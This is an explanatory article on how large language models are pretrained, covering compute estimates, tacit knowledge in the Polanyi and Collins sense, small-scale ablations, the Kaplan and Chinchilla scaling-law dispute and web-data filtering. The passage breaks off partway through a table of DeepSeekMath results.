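# Pretraining decisions for large language models and the spread of unpublished know-how

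## What pretraining is and what published papers leave out

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage in building a large language model. A program called a tokenizer cuts a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neural network learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The network is a very long series of arithmetic operations. Two networks of the same design differ only in their parameters, the numbers they multiply their input by. The parameters start out random, and training slowly adjusts all of them.

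One step of training goes like this. The network receives a batch of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The training program looks up the probability that went to the token that really came next, and from these it computes the loss, the measure of prediction error:

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens in the batch, and p is the probability that the network gave to the correct token xₜ, given everything before it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a network that gave every token equal probability would have a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. One that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.1. An algorithm called the optimiser then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The size of the change depends on the learning rate, a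 hyperparameter, meaning a setting that people choose. This repeats with a new batch many thousands of times, and sometimes millions.

Before that loop begins, the team collects text, mostly from the web, removes junk and duplicates, and sets the data mixture, which is the share of text from each source. It also chooses a tokenizer, a network design and a set of hyperparameters, usually after a series of ablations (small training runs that each change one choice). The main run can then take weeks on hundreds or thousands of chips. In its last phase, the cooldown, the team lowers the learning rate towards zero and usually trains on better data. The result is a base model, which will continue any text it is given but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training, which is later training on instructions and worked problems, teaches it to behave like one.

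### The arithmetic of a run

A short formula gives a fair estimate of the computation:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the number of arithmetic operations. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more operations. The estimate ignores some work that grows with the length of the text the network reads at once. For a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only part of the network, N should include only the parameters used to process each token.

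GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the sustained rate of a well-run Nvidia H100, one chip would take 25 years and a thousand chips would take about nine days.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, published *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long guide to training SmolLM3. This model is much smaller than GPT-3, with 3 billion parameters. It trained on 11 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 2 × 10²³ operations, nearly two thirds of GPT-3's total for a model about a fifty-eighth of the size. SmolLM3 had about 3,700 training tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. The formula C = 6ND doesn't show which is the better way to spend the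 money, and it has no term for the quality of the text or for whether the code works.

### Withheld, left out, tacit

Research papers and technical reports settle some of this, but according to Hugging Face, such reports "only show what worked", and do so with some rosy hindsight. The guide's opening lists what they skip: debugging at two in the morning, loss spikes (sudden rises in the loss), and a tensor parallelism bug that quietly damaged a run. Tensor parallelism splits one layer's arithmetic across several chips. Lewis Tunstall, who leads post-training at the company, writes in the abstract of a lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper".

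This is testimony from a single company with a stake in openness, and nobody there counted the decisions. But the guide's length is some evidence, since it covers one small model and its writers admit that it is too long to read in one sitting.

Know-how can be missing from a paper for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

Developers withhold some of this information on purpose. OpenAI built Codex, the model behind the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and kept it closed source. To reproduce it, Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow had to assemble their own collection of code, The Stack, and train their own model, StarCoder, on it. Hugging Face started its first large project for a similar reason. After GPT-3, its staff worried that the knowledge would stay within a few industrial laboratories. Dozens of contributors then spent a year building the software,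 tokenizer and text for BLOOM, an open model of the same size.

Papers also leave out know-how that nobody intends to hide. Failures are the most obvious example. The SmolLM3 team restarted a training run after a trillion tokens, which by the formula is about 1.8 × 10²² operations. A conventional report could describe the finished model accurately without mentioning the restart. Writers also skip what they expect readers to know. Few teams design a model from scratch: Qwen's first models started from the architecture of Meta's Llama, and Kimi K2 started from that of DeepSeek-V3. "We follow Llama" is a complete description for someone who has trained a Llama-style model, but it leaves out much of what other readers would need to know.

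Then there is know-how that its owners have never put into words. Suppose an engineer watches the loss jump in the third week of a run and decides, correctly, to leave it alone because it "looks like" the sort of spike that recovers. She might name one or two signs afterwards. She could probably not write down a rule that would let a newcomer make the same call. Hugging Face describes training as a "learning-by-doing discipline" in which teams improve with each model they train, and that is what one would expect if judgement of this sort matters. (It is also what one would expect if they were just accumulating unpublished notes.)

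### The laser builders

Knowledge of this last sort is called tacit. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can recognize a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. He thought an art of this kind passes from master to apprentice by example rather than by instructions.

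The best-known field evidence comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who had never heard of Polanyi when he gathered it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins recalls that a referee told him he was writing about tacit knowledge. Collins was studying the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Its builder must get an even electrical discharge through the gas before the discharge collapses into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory managed this in 1968 and announced it in 1970, once the work was declassified. The device was not expensive, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

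For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed people at all seven British laboratories he found that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and later at the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Of the twelve transfers of know-how he mapped, four involved someone going to work somewhere else for a while. Two attempts to learn from someone who had "all the particulars" but had never built the laser both failed. Many who visited a laboratory with a working laser also failed at first and had to call again.

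The main problem was that the builders did not know which details mattered. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed precise machining. A laboratory that tried to machine them precisely found it impossible. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked fine. Reticence also played a part. Several scientists answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

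Collins did not claim that building from paper was impossible, and he admitted that he had picked a new, experimental field that suited his thesis. He also mentions a later article that included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group that set out to follow it began by phoning its authors, and after the call they switched the electrodes from aluminium to graphite.

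Pretraining is easier to copy than a laser in one respect, because a team can copy code and settings exactly but nobody can copy a piece of metal exactly. It is harder in another, because failure is less obvious. Collins added in *Changing Order* (1985) that scientists could not tell whether they had the expertise until they tried to build the laser. Once they tried, they knew, because a laser either fires or it doesn't. A language model with a bug in its training code will often still train, and its loss will still fall, but less than it should have.

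### Relational, somatic, collective

Much later Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stands in the way of writing it down.

Relational tacit knowledge could be written down, but goes unshared for ordinary reasons. Someone may be keeping a secret, or the expert may not realise what the learner needs to hear and the learner may not know what to ask. A pretraining team might publish its learning rate but leave out a small constant inside the optimiser, because its code has set that constant for years and nobody thinks of it as a choice. Adding one line to the paper would fix the omission. Collins's category includes deliberate secrets, so it is wider than "tacit" in the everyday sense of a skill one cannot describe.

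Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies and brains without being able to say how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Pretraining involves little bodily skill, and an engineer's skill at judging a loss spike by eye is about the closest thing to it. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents software that tries to recover tacit knowledge from papers, gives the similar example of judging from training logs whether an implementation is correct.

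Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people learn it by living in that community. In Collins's example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the work, but how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable is a social judgement. Pretraining also has social standards that change with the field, such as what counts as a well-written web page, or how large a gain on a noisy test has to be before colleagues will accept a change to the recipe.

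A second case from physics shows that some missing know-how is easy to write down and some is not. For about twenty years, a Moscow group reported that sapphire crystals kept vibrating far longer than any Western laboratory could confirm. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) follows a Glasgow team that matched the result in 1999, after a week in Moscow and two visits from a Russian colleague. Some of what the team had been missing was almost trivial. The Russians hung the crystal on a very short thread, which a diagram in one of their publications showed, but readers could easily take the drawing as schematic. They also made their trial runs at a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time. The Glasgow leader thought the most important thing his team had learned was patience. They would get the same figure several times in a morning and be tempted to believe it,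 whereas the Russian went on varying the set-up by tiny amounts for days. A paper can easily tell readers to use a short thread, but telling them to be more patient doesn't help much if they have never seen how much patience the work takes.

### How much could someone write down?

Collins holds that relational and somatic knowledge can be made explicit in principle, in the somatic case by building a machine that does the same thing. He thinks collective knowledge cannot, "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius may prove him wrong. He also says that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational. Those who failed to build a laser from written sources therefore seem to have lacked knowledge that could mostly have been written down, had anyone known what to write. If pretraining is similar, frank guides and released code should gradually close much of the gap.

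Other writers distinguish tacit from explicit knowledge differently, and Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) survey the dispute in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*. The management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi thought that people regularly turn tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge through metaphors, analogies and models. Tsoukas replied that people can display a skill and talk about it but never convert it. Polanyi himself thought the question slightly misconceived, because people need tacit understanding to use any explicit knowledge. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, thinks Collins is too quick to treat relational knowledge as the dull category, because the border between tacit and explicit blurs there. That seems right for pretraining, since a trade secret may be philosophically dull and still delay a rival by a year. Researchers have also found that tacit knowledge matters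 in making nuclear weapons, where the stakes are higher.

Early laser builders copied a short electrical lead from working designs without knowing that its length mattered. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, the philosopher Tim Thornton (2013) asks in what sense this was knowledge if nobody knew it. His objection also applies to a pretraining team that starts from someone else's proven settings. Hugging Face recommends doing this because the team inherits years of other people's debugging along with the settings. Teams can pass on that benefit by copying the settings, without anyone having to understand why they work.

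*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can infer experts' unspoken know-how from their recorded decisions and put it into words for novices. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) doubt that models can capture the know-how scientists hold collectively. According to Chuma and colleagues' summary, they argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously by talking in small closed groups, to which models currently have no access. Both papers could be right. A pretraining team leaves a detailed record of its decisions in logs, settings and code changes, but that record is stored on the laboratory's own servers, so the laboratory is best placed to have a model read it.

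## Testing choices on small models before the large run

Most of the decisions in such a record come out of one simple routine. A team starts from a design that someone has already trained successfully and changes one thing. It trains a small model with the change and another without it, compares the two, and keeps the change or drops it. Then it tries the next idea, often dozens of times over, before committing weeks of computing to the full-size model. Each of these small tests is an ablation. (Surgeons use the word for removing tissue, but in machine learning an ablation can just as well add something.)

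### Starting from someone else's design

Hugging Face advises teams to pick a published model of about the size they want as their baseline, as the developers of Qwen and Kimi K2 did. Even Meta, which had the resources to experiment, built Llama 3 on Llama 2.

*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes choosing a model's design under a deadline. Marin is a laboratory that builds language models in public, and Larry Dial led the design of its largest, which has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. The team had 768 Nvidia GB200 chips from mid-July 2026 and wanted a finished model by December, which left little time to recover from a failed run. Two earlier Marin models had trained without a loss spike. That evidence would not have applied to a very different design, so Dial wanted a larger benefit from any component that differed greatly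 from those in the earlier models. He also wanted the model to resemble those in the literature so that the team could rely on other people's results in post-training.

A successful run shows that its settings work together under the conditions of that run, but not that each setting is a good one. The warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs to its full value, is an example. Hugging Face tabulates the settings of eight well-documented models, and six of them have a warm-up of 2,000 steps. The six range from SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion. Their batch sizes also differ, so 2,000 steps cover under 5 billion tokens for SmolLM3 and about 25 billion for DeepSeek-V3. It seems more likely that 2,000 worked and nobody had a reason to change it than that every team tested it and arrived at the same number.

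That may be harmless, but other defaults aren't. Weight decay steadily pulls a network's parameters towards zero, which discourages it from memorising its training text. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied training with plenty of chips but a fixed amount of text, which the model has to see repeatedly. The best weight decay was 30 times the standard value. Sometimes a team keeps a default even though it knows of an improvement. According to *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI used an existing OpenAI tokenizer for its 2026 model because it fitted the tools its engineers already had, although tokenizers the company had trained itself had given some improvement.

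Inherited settings can also matter more than the people using them realise. Z-loss is a small penalty that stops a network's raw output scores from growing too large. In Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, a list of small experiments with one-line verdicts, the entry for it reads "z-loss seems not harmful. We'll use it." Dial later found that without z-loss the loss blew up, but only in runs that were unusually long for the size of the model. Z-loss would have looked useless in a short test, and an engineer might have removed it.

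### One change at a time

The SmolLM3 team's rule was "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps". A change passed if it improved the abilities the team cared about, or if it brought another benefit, such as lower memory use or steadier training, without hurting performance more than the team found acceptable. Deciding how much loss was acceptable left a good deal to judgement. Each change that passed became part of the baseline for testing the next idea. Because components interact, the order in which a team tests changes can affect the final design. Hugging Face suggests removing accepted changes one at a time to check them, if there is enough computing time.

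The team ran most of its tests on a 1-billion-parameter model copied from the design of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and trained on 45 billion tokens of text. About 70% of the text was educational web pages, 20% was Python code and 10% was mathematics. One test took a day and a half on a single machine with eight H100s. (The published settings file would stop training at 30 billion tokens, but a day and a half at the stated speed comes to 45 billion.) Each test varied either the model's design or the text and held the other fixed. When a change added parameters, the team sometimes removed some elsewhere, because the model might otherwise have done better just by being larger.

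For other tests, it trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, a little under 1% of the final amount. Kimi's developers couldn't do that often with a trillion-parameter model, so they ran some tests on a 3-billion-parameter stand-in.

For many design choices, comparing the two models' losses is enough, but this doesn't work for choices of training data or tokenizer. A model that trains on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one that trains on web pages because Wikipedia is easier to predict, which doesn't make the model more capable. Losses from different tokenizers aren't comparable either, since each tokenizer cuts the text into different pieces. So the team also used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Small models struggle with questions that ask for A, B, C or D, so the team instead checked to which of the possible answers the model assigned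 the highest probability.

To save time it used only 1,000 questions from most benchmarks. A model that gets half of 1,000 questions right has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point gain on one benchmark means very little. (Comparing two models question by question narrows this somewhat.)

Teams under pressure break the one-change rule. The American start-up Arcee AI spent about $20 million, half the venture capital it had raised, on training Trinity Large, a mixture of experts with 400 billion parameters. According to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, early runs failed because some experts stopped receiving tokens and the model stopped improving. Short of time, the company introduced six stabilising measures at once. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model then trained on 17 trillion tokens with no loss spikes.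 This was probably the right call for Arcee, but nobody can tell from the successful run which of the six measures stabilised training, and anyone who takes Trinity as a baseline will inherit all of them.

Testing properly isn't cheap. The SmolLM3 team ran more than 100 ablations, and its computing time divides up like this:

| Use | GPU-hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 276,480 | 63% |
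| Ablations for pretraining | 69,120 | 16% |
| Ablations for the later mid-training phase | 46,080 | 11% |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 | 11% |

Ablations and debugging took about 37% of the total, for a small model with a fairly conventional design. (Hugging Face gives 15 days for the pretraining ablations in its cost table but 20 in its text; using 20 would raise the share to 40%.) A team that could copy the finished settings would save much of this, but it would still have to debug its own machines.

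### Results that did not carry over

If a change hurts a small model, Hugging Face rules it out for the large one, but if it helps, the team still wants a longer test on something closer to full size before believing the result. Ruling out changes early saves a lot of computing and is probably right most of the time. However, Hugging Face itself mentions that training on scientific papers from arXiv can make a model worse, "especially for smaller models". A team that follows the rule strictly will throw out changes whose harm would have shrunk as the model grew.

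Some results reverse as the run gets longer, so stopping a test early can lead a team to the wrong conclusion. Marin tested training with 8-bit integer arithmetic, which is much faster on suitable chips. Early in training, it reached a given loss sooner than ordinary arithmetic did, but later it seemed to take longer.

Other faults don't appear in a small test. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model reused most of the recipe from its 8-billion-parameter one. Marin reports that this mostly worked, except that the loss became unstable at around 70,000 to 80,000 steps. SmolLM3's small tests were set to stop at 20,000 steps, according to their settings file. Those tests also ran without tensor parallelism, so they couldn't have caught the bug in it that later forced the team to restart its main run.

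Dial worried most about problems of this kind, which nobody knows to look for. In the month before launch, he used the new chips as heavily as he could and looked through a lot of plots by hand. In about one run in ten, a bug made the measured size of the network's output layer collapse at about one step in 10,000. Another setting looked fine until he raised the learning rate for one part of the network by a fifth. Spikes in the gradient, the slope that the optimiser follows, then grew from up to about 6 times the gradient's usual size to about 60 times.

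Microsoft AI observed that the gains from new designs and new data often shrink as compute grows. A comparison at one model size can't reveal this, so developers repeat the comparison at several sizes.

### Scaling laws

When people train a series of models of increasing size, the loss falls in a regular way:

L(C) = E + K·C^(−γ)

L(C) is the loss after a run of C operations. E is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how long the model trains, because nobody can predict text perfectly. K and γ are constants that differ between recipes. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above E. To forecast a large run, a team trains several small models, fits E, K and γ to their losses, and puts the large run's C into the formula.

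This formula doesn't show how to divide the compute between a larger model and more text. For that, the usual scaling law has separate terms for parameters and tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite network, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having a finite amount of text. With compute fixed at C = 6ND, a larger N means a smaller D. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the best N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both should grow with the square root of compute. The formula assumes that no text is repeated, and it has no term for the overfitting that sets in when a large network is trained on a small collection many times.

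### How Kaplan and Chinchilla came to disagree

The values of α and β matter a great deal, and two well-known papers reported different ones. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) concluded that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, so a team with ten times the compute should make its model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3, which had a very low ratio of text to parameters, followed a few months later.

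Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They estimated that the best model size and amount of training text each grow with compute raised to a power of about 0.5. Ten times the compute should therefore go to a model with about 3.2 times the parameters, trained on about 3.2 times the text. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier Gopher had used about the same compute, but with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests, and many people took from this a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

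Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to learning-rate decay. A model does noticeably better once its learning rate has come down. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule and taken losses from partway through it, when the learning rate was still high, as the results for shorter training. This made short training look worse than it was.

That sensible explanation seems to have been mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result, then changed the procedure one step at a time until they got Hoffmann's. Three details accounted for the gap. Kaplan's team had left the network's last layer out of its count of operations. It had tuned the optimiser the same way for every size of model, although small models need different settings. It had also given every model the same warm-up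 of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. By the 20-token rule, a model with 50 million parameters should stop training after 1 billion tokens, before its warm-up ended. On a small budget, only the tiniest models got through enough text to finish warming up, so small budgets seemed to favour tiny models and the trend line to larger budgets came out too steep. Once Porian and colleagues had fixed all three details, careful learning-rate decay turned out not to be essential.

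*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) puts more weight on parameter counting. Kaplan's team had left out the embeddings, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This table holds about 0.4% of the parameters in GPT-3. In a four-layer network with the same vocabulary and rows of 256 numbers, it holds about 13 million parameters, while the rest of the network holds about 3 million. Since the table's share shrinks as models grow, a count without it rises faster than the true total. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate small models, left out the embeddings, and got an exponent close to Kaplan's. The two explanations overlap, but Porian and colleagues retrained the models, so theirs is the more direct evidence that counting was only part of the problem.

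In the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best division of compute between model size and data in three ways. The one based on the formula for L(N, D) gave a smaller model than the other two. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, recovered the data from one of the paper's charts and fitted the formula again. It found that the published constants fitted the data badly, and that the published margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. One of the original authors later explained that the fitting program had stopped too early.

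| | E | A | α | B | β | Best model for Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 32 billion parameters, 3.0 trillion tokens |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, refitted | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2085.4 | 0.366 | 73 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |

The last column follows from the condition above, with C = 5.9 × 10²³. The refitted formula gives almost exactly the model that DeepMind built, while the published one gives a model less than half the size, partly because DeepMind rounded the exponents to two decimal places. DeepMind's advice was sound, but anyone who relied on the published formula would have got a different answer.

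### What developers do now

Few developers still choose the balance of model size and training text that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers train them on far more text than Chinchilla's rule suggests. SmolLM3, at 3,700 tokens per parameter, is an extreme case. Microsoft AI puts its main runs at 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter (a parameter used for a given token). It runs most design tests for its mixture-of-experts model at 100 to 200, which it regards as near the optimum for that design.

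The method of fitting curves to small runs is still very much in use, mainly for choosing between designs. Microsoft AI lays out what it calls a scaling ladder of eight models, from 365 million active parameters to about 36 billion. The number of layers fixes nearly everything else about each model. The team trains the baseline at several sizes and fits the formula for L(C). Then it trains a candidate design, and if the candidate reaches a loss of L′ with C′ operations, it works out how much compute the baseline would have needed to get there:

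efficiency gain = (compute the baseline needs to reach L′) / C′

A gain of 1.3 means the baseline would need 30% more compute to perform as well. The team repeats the comparison at several budgets to see whether the gain lasts, then adds accepted changes to the next version of the ladder.

The same calculation can use training time instead of operations, and the result can differ. Microsoft AI's baseline alternated ordinary layers with mixture-of-experts layers, and one alternative put experts in every layer. The alternative had a gain of 1.03 when measured in operations but 0.82 when measured in time on the company's own chips, and the company kept its baseline. Another laboratory with the same findings but different software might reasonably have chosen the alternative.

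The company measures loss on nearly 40 private collections of text, such as internal code and commissioned solutions to mathematics problems. Code counts for half of the combined score, a choice that reflects the model's intended use. The choice of text matters because a falling average loss can hide uneven progress across different kinds of text. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models with matched compute to track how the gaps in loss between kinds of text change with scale.

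### Marin's published forecast

A good fit to old runs is weak evidence for a scaling law, since whoever fits it can choose the formula and drop points that don't match. Marin publishes its predictions before the run ends. In spring 2026 it launched a training run of about 10²³ operations for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, on a trillion tokens. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the predicted loss as 2.252. The final loss "landed within 1%" of that, according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026), so it was between about 2.23 and 2.27.

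A forecast error of 1% is larger than it sounds, because most of the loss is irreducible. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, the best possible run of 10²³ operations ends at a loss of about 2.03, of which 1.82 is the irreducible part, E. One per cent of 2.03 is nearly a tenth of the part that training can still reduce, and removing that much takes about 1.7 times the compute. Marin used different text and a different design, so this is only a rough guide. Developers care about efficiency gains of 1.3 times, which an error of this size could easily hide.

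Marin had done better with an ordinary network of 25 billion parameters. Marin's *About Delphi* reports a forecast within 0.2% of the final loss, from small runs that used 300 times less compute than the large one. By the same arithmetic, that error is equivalent to misjudging compute by about a tenth. Forecasting what a model can do is harder because, on Marin's benchmarks, accuracy stays near chance in runs below about 10²¹ operations, even though the probability of the right answer is rising. The team therefore forecasts that probability first and converts it to accuracy with a curve fitted to other people's models.

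Two or three successes from one team don't establish how often such forecasts fail. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *Conformalized Scaling Laws* finds that the standard margins of error are too narrow for predictions far beyond the range of the small runs. For Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, Hall writes, the team "yolo'd the hypers" (guessed the hyperparameters) and had to repair the run when the loss began to spike. Since then it has looked for recipes whose best settings change smoothly with model size. Dial says that a public forecast only means something if the team launches a design it trusts to scale predictably, so the forecasts are accurate partly because Marin avoids designs whose results it can't forecast.

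Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public prediction of the 535-billion-parameter model's score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss on text from many sources. In early September, Hall described the run as almost boringly close to its predictions. Pretraining finished on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, 25 times the compute of the 129-billion-parameter run.

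## Choosing and mixing the training text

A scaling law describes one training recipe, which includes the training text. Hugging Face considers the text the most important part because, in its experience, better data has usually improved models more than better network design has. The company builds and publishes datasets, so it has some reason to favour this view. But Microsoft AI, which keeps its training text private, came to much the same conclusion while training MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens.

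### Collecting pages and extracting the text

Most training text comes from the web. A team can run its own crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages, or it can start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has taken snapshots of the web since 2007. The archive saves a lot of engineering, and other researchers can check the work because they can start from the same pages. A private crawler may reach pages that competitors don't have, but running one takes money and expertise. Microsoft AI used both. Its own crawl shrank like this:

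| Stage | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Crawled and converted to text | 1.2 trillion |
| Blocked sites, adult content and other unwanted pages removed | 794 billion |
| Exact duplicates removed | 423 billion |
| Near-duplicates removed | 190 billion, of which 73 billion in English |
| English pages left after quality filtering | 4.6 billion |

The last row covers only general pages, because pages on science and code went through their own filters. About one English page in sixteen passed the last step.

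Saved web pages are full of menus, cookie notices and formatting code, so the team has to extract the text. Common Crawl supplies a free, ready-made text version. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe building a public collection of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. They found that the ready-made version kept too much menu text, so they ran an open-source extractor, trafilatura, on the raw pages instead. Small models trained on 28 billion tokens of its output clearly beat those trained on the ready-made text.

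Microsoft AI also uses trafilatura for most pages, but it found that standard tools often drop equations and code while keeping the prose around them. For science pages, it wrote its own converter and had a language model mark each section to keep or remove. For Wikipedia, it trained on the raw markup, which is about three times as long as the cleaned-up text, because cleaned-up versions gave worse results. "We extracted the text with trafilatura" would be a fair one-line summary, but it would omit most of what another lab trying to follow the method needs.

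### Removing duplicates

The web is full of copies, which waste computing time and encourage a model to memorise. Finding exact copies is easy. For near-copies, most teams use a method called MinHash. FineWeb's version cuts each page into overlapping sequences of five words. A hash function turns every sequence into a number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each page. Two pages have the same smallest number with probability s, where s is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two pages together. The program does this with 112 hash functions, sorts the results into 14 groups of 8, and counts two pages as duplicates if all 8 numbers match in any group. The probability of that is

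P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is about 5% when s is 0.5, 77% when s is 0.75 and almost 100% when s is 0.9. Other groupings would change the similarity threshold, so a paper that mentions MinHash without these numbers leaves out how similar two pages had to be to count as duplicates.

A team also has to decide how widely to search for duplicates. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, working from the newest to the oldest. This discarded up to 90% of the oldest snapshots, and models trained on the result performed barely better than models trained with the duplicates left in. To find out why, they trained one model on what was left of a 2013 snapshot and another on the text removed from it, and the second model performed better. The process kept an old page only if no later snapshot had a copy, and the pages it kept included a lot of advertising and incoherent lists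 of keywords. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and worked much better.

The team compared the failed version with the better one on more than 50 statistics, tested 16 filtering rules based on the comparison, and kept three. One drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. Together, the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

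Microsoft AI removes duplicates across all its sources and reports that rigorous deduplication helped in many experiments. This may be compatible with FineWeb's finding, because Microsoft AI then discards the worst 70% of general English pages, which probably removes much of the junk that FineWeb's first attempt left behind. Microsoft AI's models are also far larger and memorise more. A team that copied either deduplication policy without the rest of the pipeline could easily get a poor result.

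When the same document appears in two of its datasets, Microsoft AI keeps it only in the one that ranks higher on a fixed list. This makes experiments harder to interpret, because changing one dataset can shift documents out of another. The first dataset will then seem to have gained something, although the text as a whole is the same.

### Building a quality classifier

Simple rules can catch a list of keywords but not a dull or worthless article. For that, developers train a classifier, a small model that scores pages. Penedo and colleagues describe each step for FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb:

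1. They asked Meta's Llama 3 70B to rate 460,000 random web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding points for each criterion a page met. The instructions stressed school-level knowledge, because otherwise the model tended to favour highly technical pages.
2. They converted each page into a list of numbers with an existing embedding model, which gives similar texts similar numbers.
3. They fitted a linear regression that predicts Llama's rating from those numbers, using 410,000 of the pages, and checked it on the other 50,000.
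4. They scored all 15 trillion tokens, which took 6,000 GPU-hours, and kept the pages that scored 3 or more.

About 1.3 trillion tokens remained. The team then trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb and another on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu. The filtered text raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Guessing scores about 25% on both, so the MMLU score rose from about 8 points above chance to about 12.

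The filter also has drawbacks. It favours pages on education and history over pages on business, entertainment and travel, and the model trained on the filtered text was worse at predicting Reddit posts. The cut-off of 3 was a compromise between performance on knowledge tests and on others, such as HellaSwag, which tests common sense. A cut-off of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), about four times as many as a cut-off of 3. The classifier's 82% accuracy measures only how well it agrees with Llama 3, so the gains on MMLU and ARC are better evidence that Llama's ratings are useful for choosing training text.

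Microsoft AI's classifier combines scores for properties such as factual accuracy, writing quality and density of information. Microsoft AI discloses that it discards the bottom 70% of text, but it doesn't disclose the examples it used to train the classifier, and without them the 70% figure isn't much use to anyone else.

### Why scientific papers can make a model worse

The warning about arXiv papers comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The team trained a general model with 1.3 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens of arXiv text, and a coding model with 7 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens. They tried two versions of the arXiv text, and the ranges below cover both.

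| Test | 1.3B before | 1.3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 2.9% | 2.7–3.3% | 29.0% | 23.6–28.1% |
| Science questions from MMLU | 19.5% | 9.0–15.7% | 38.1% | 35.2–35.8% |
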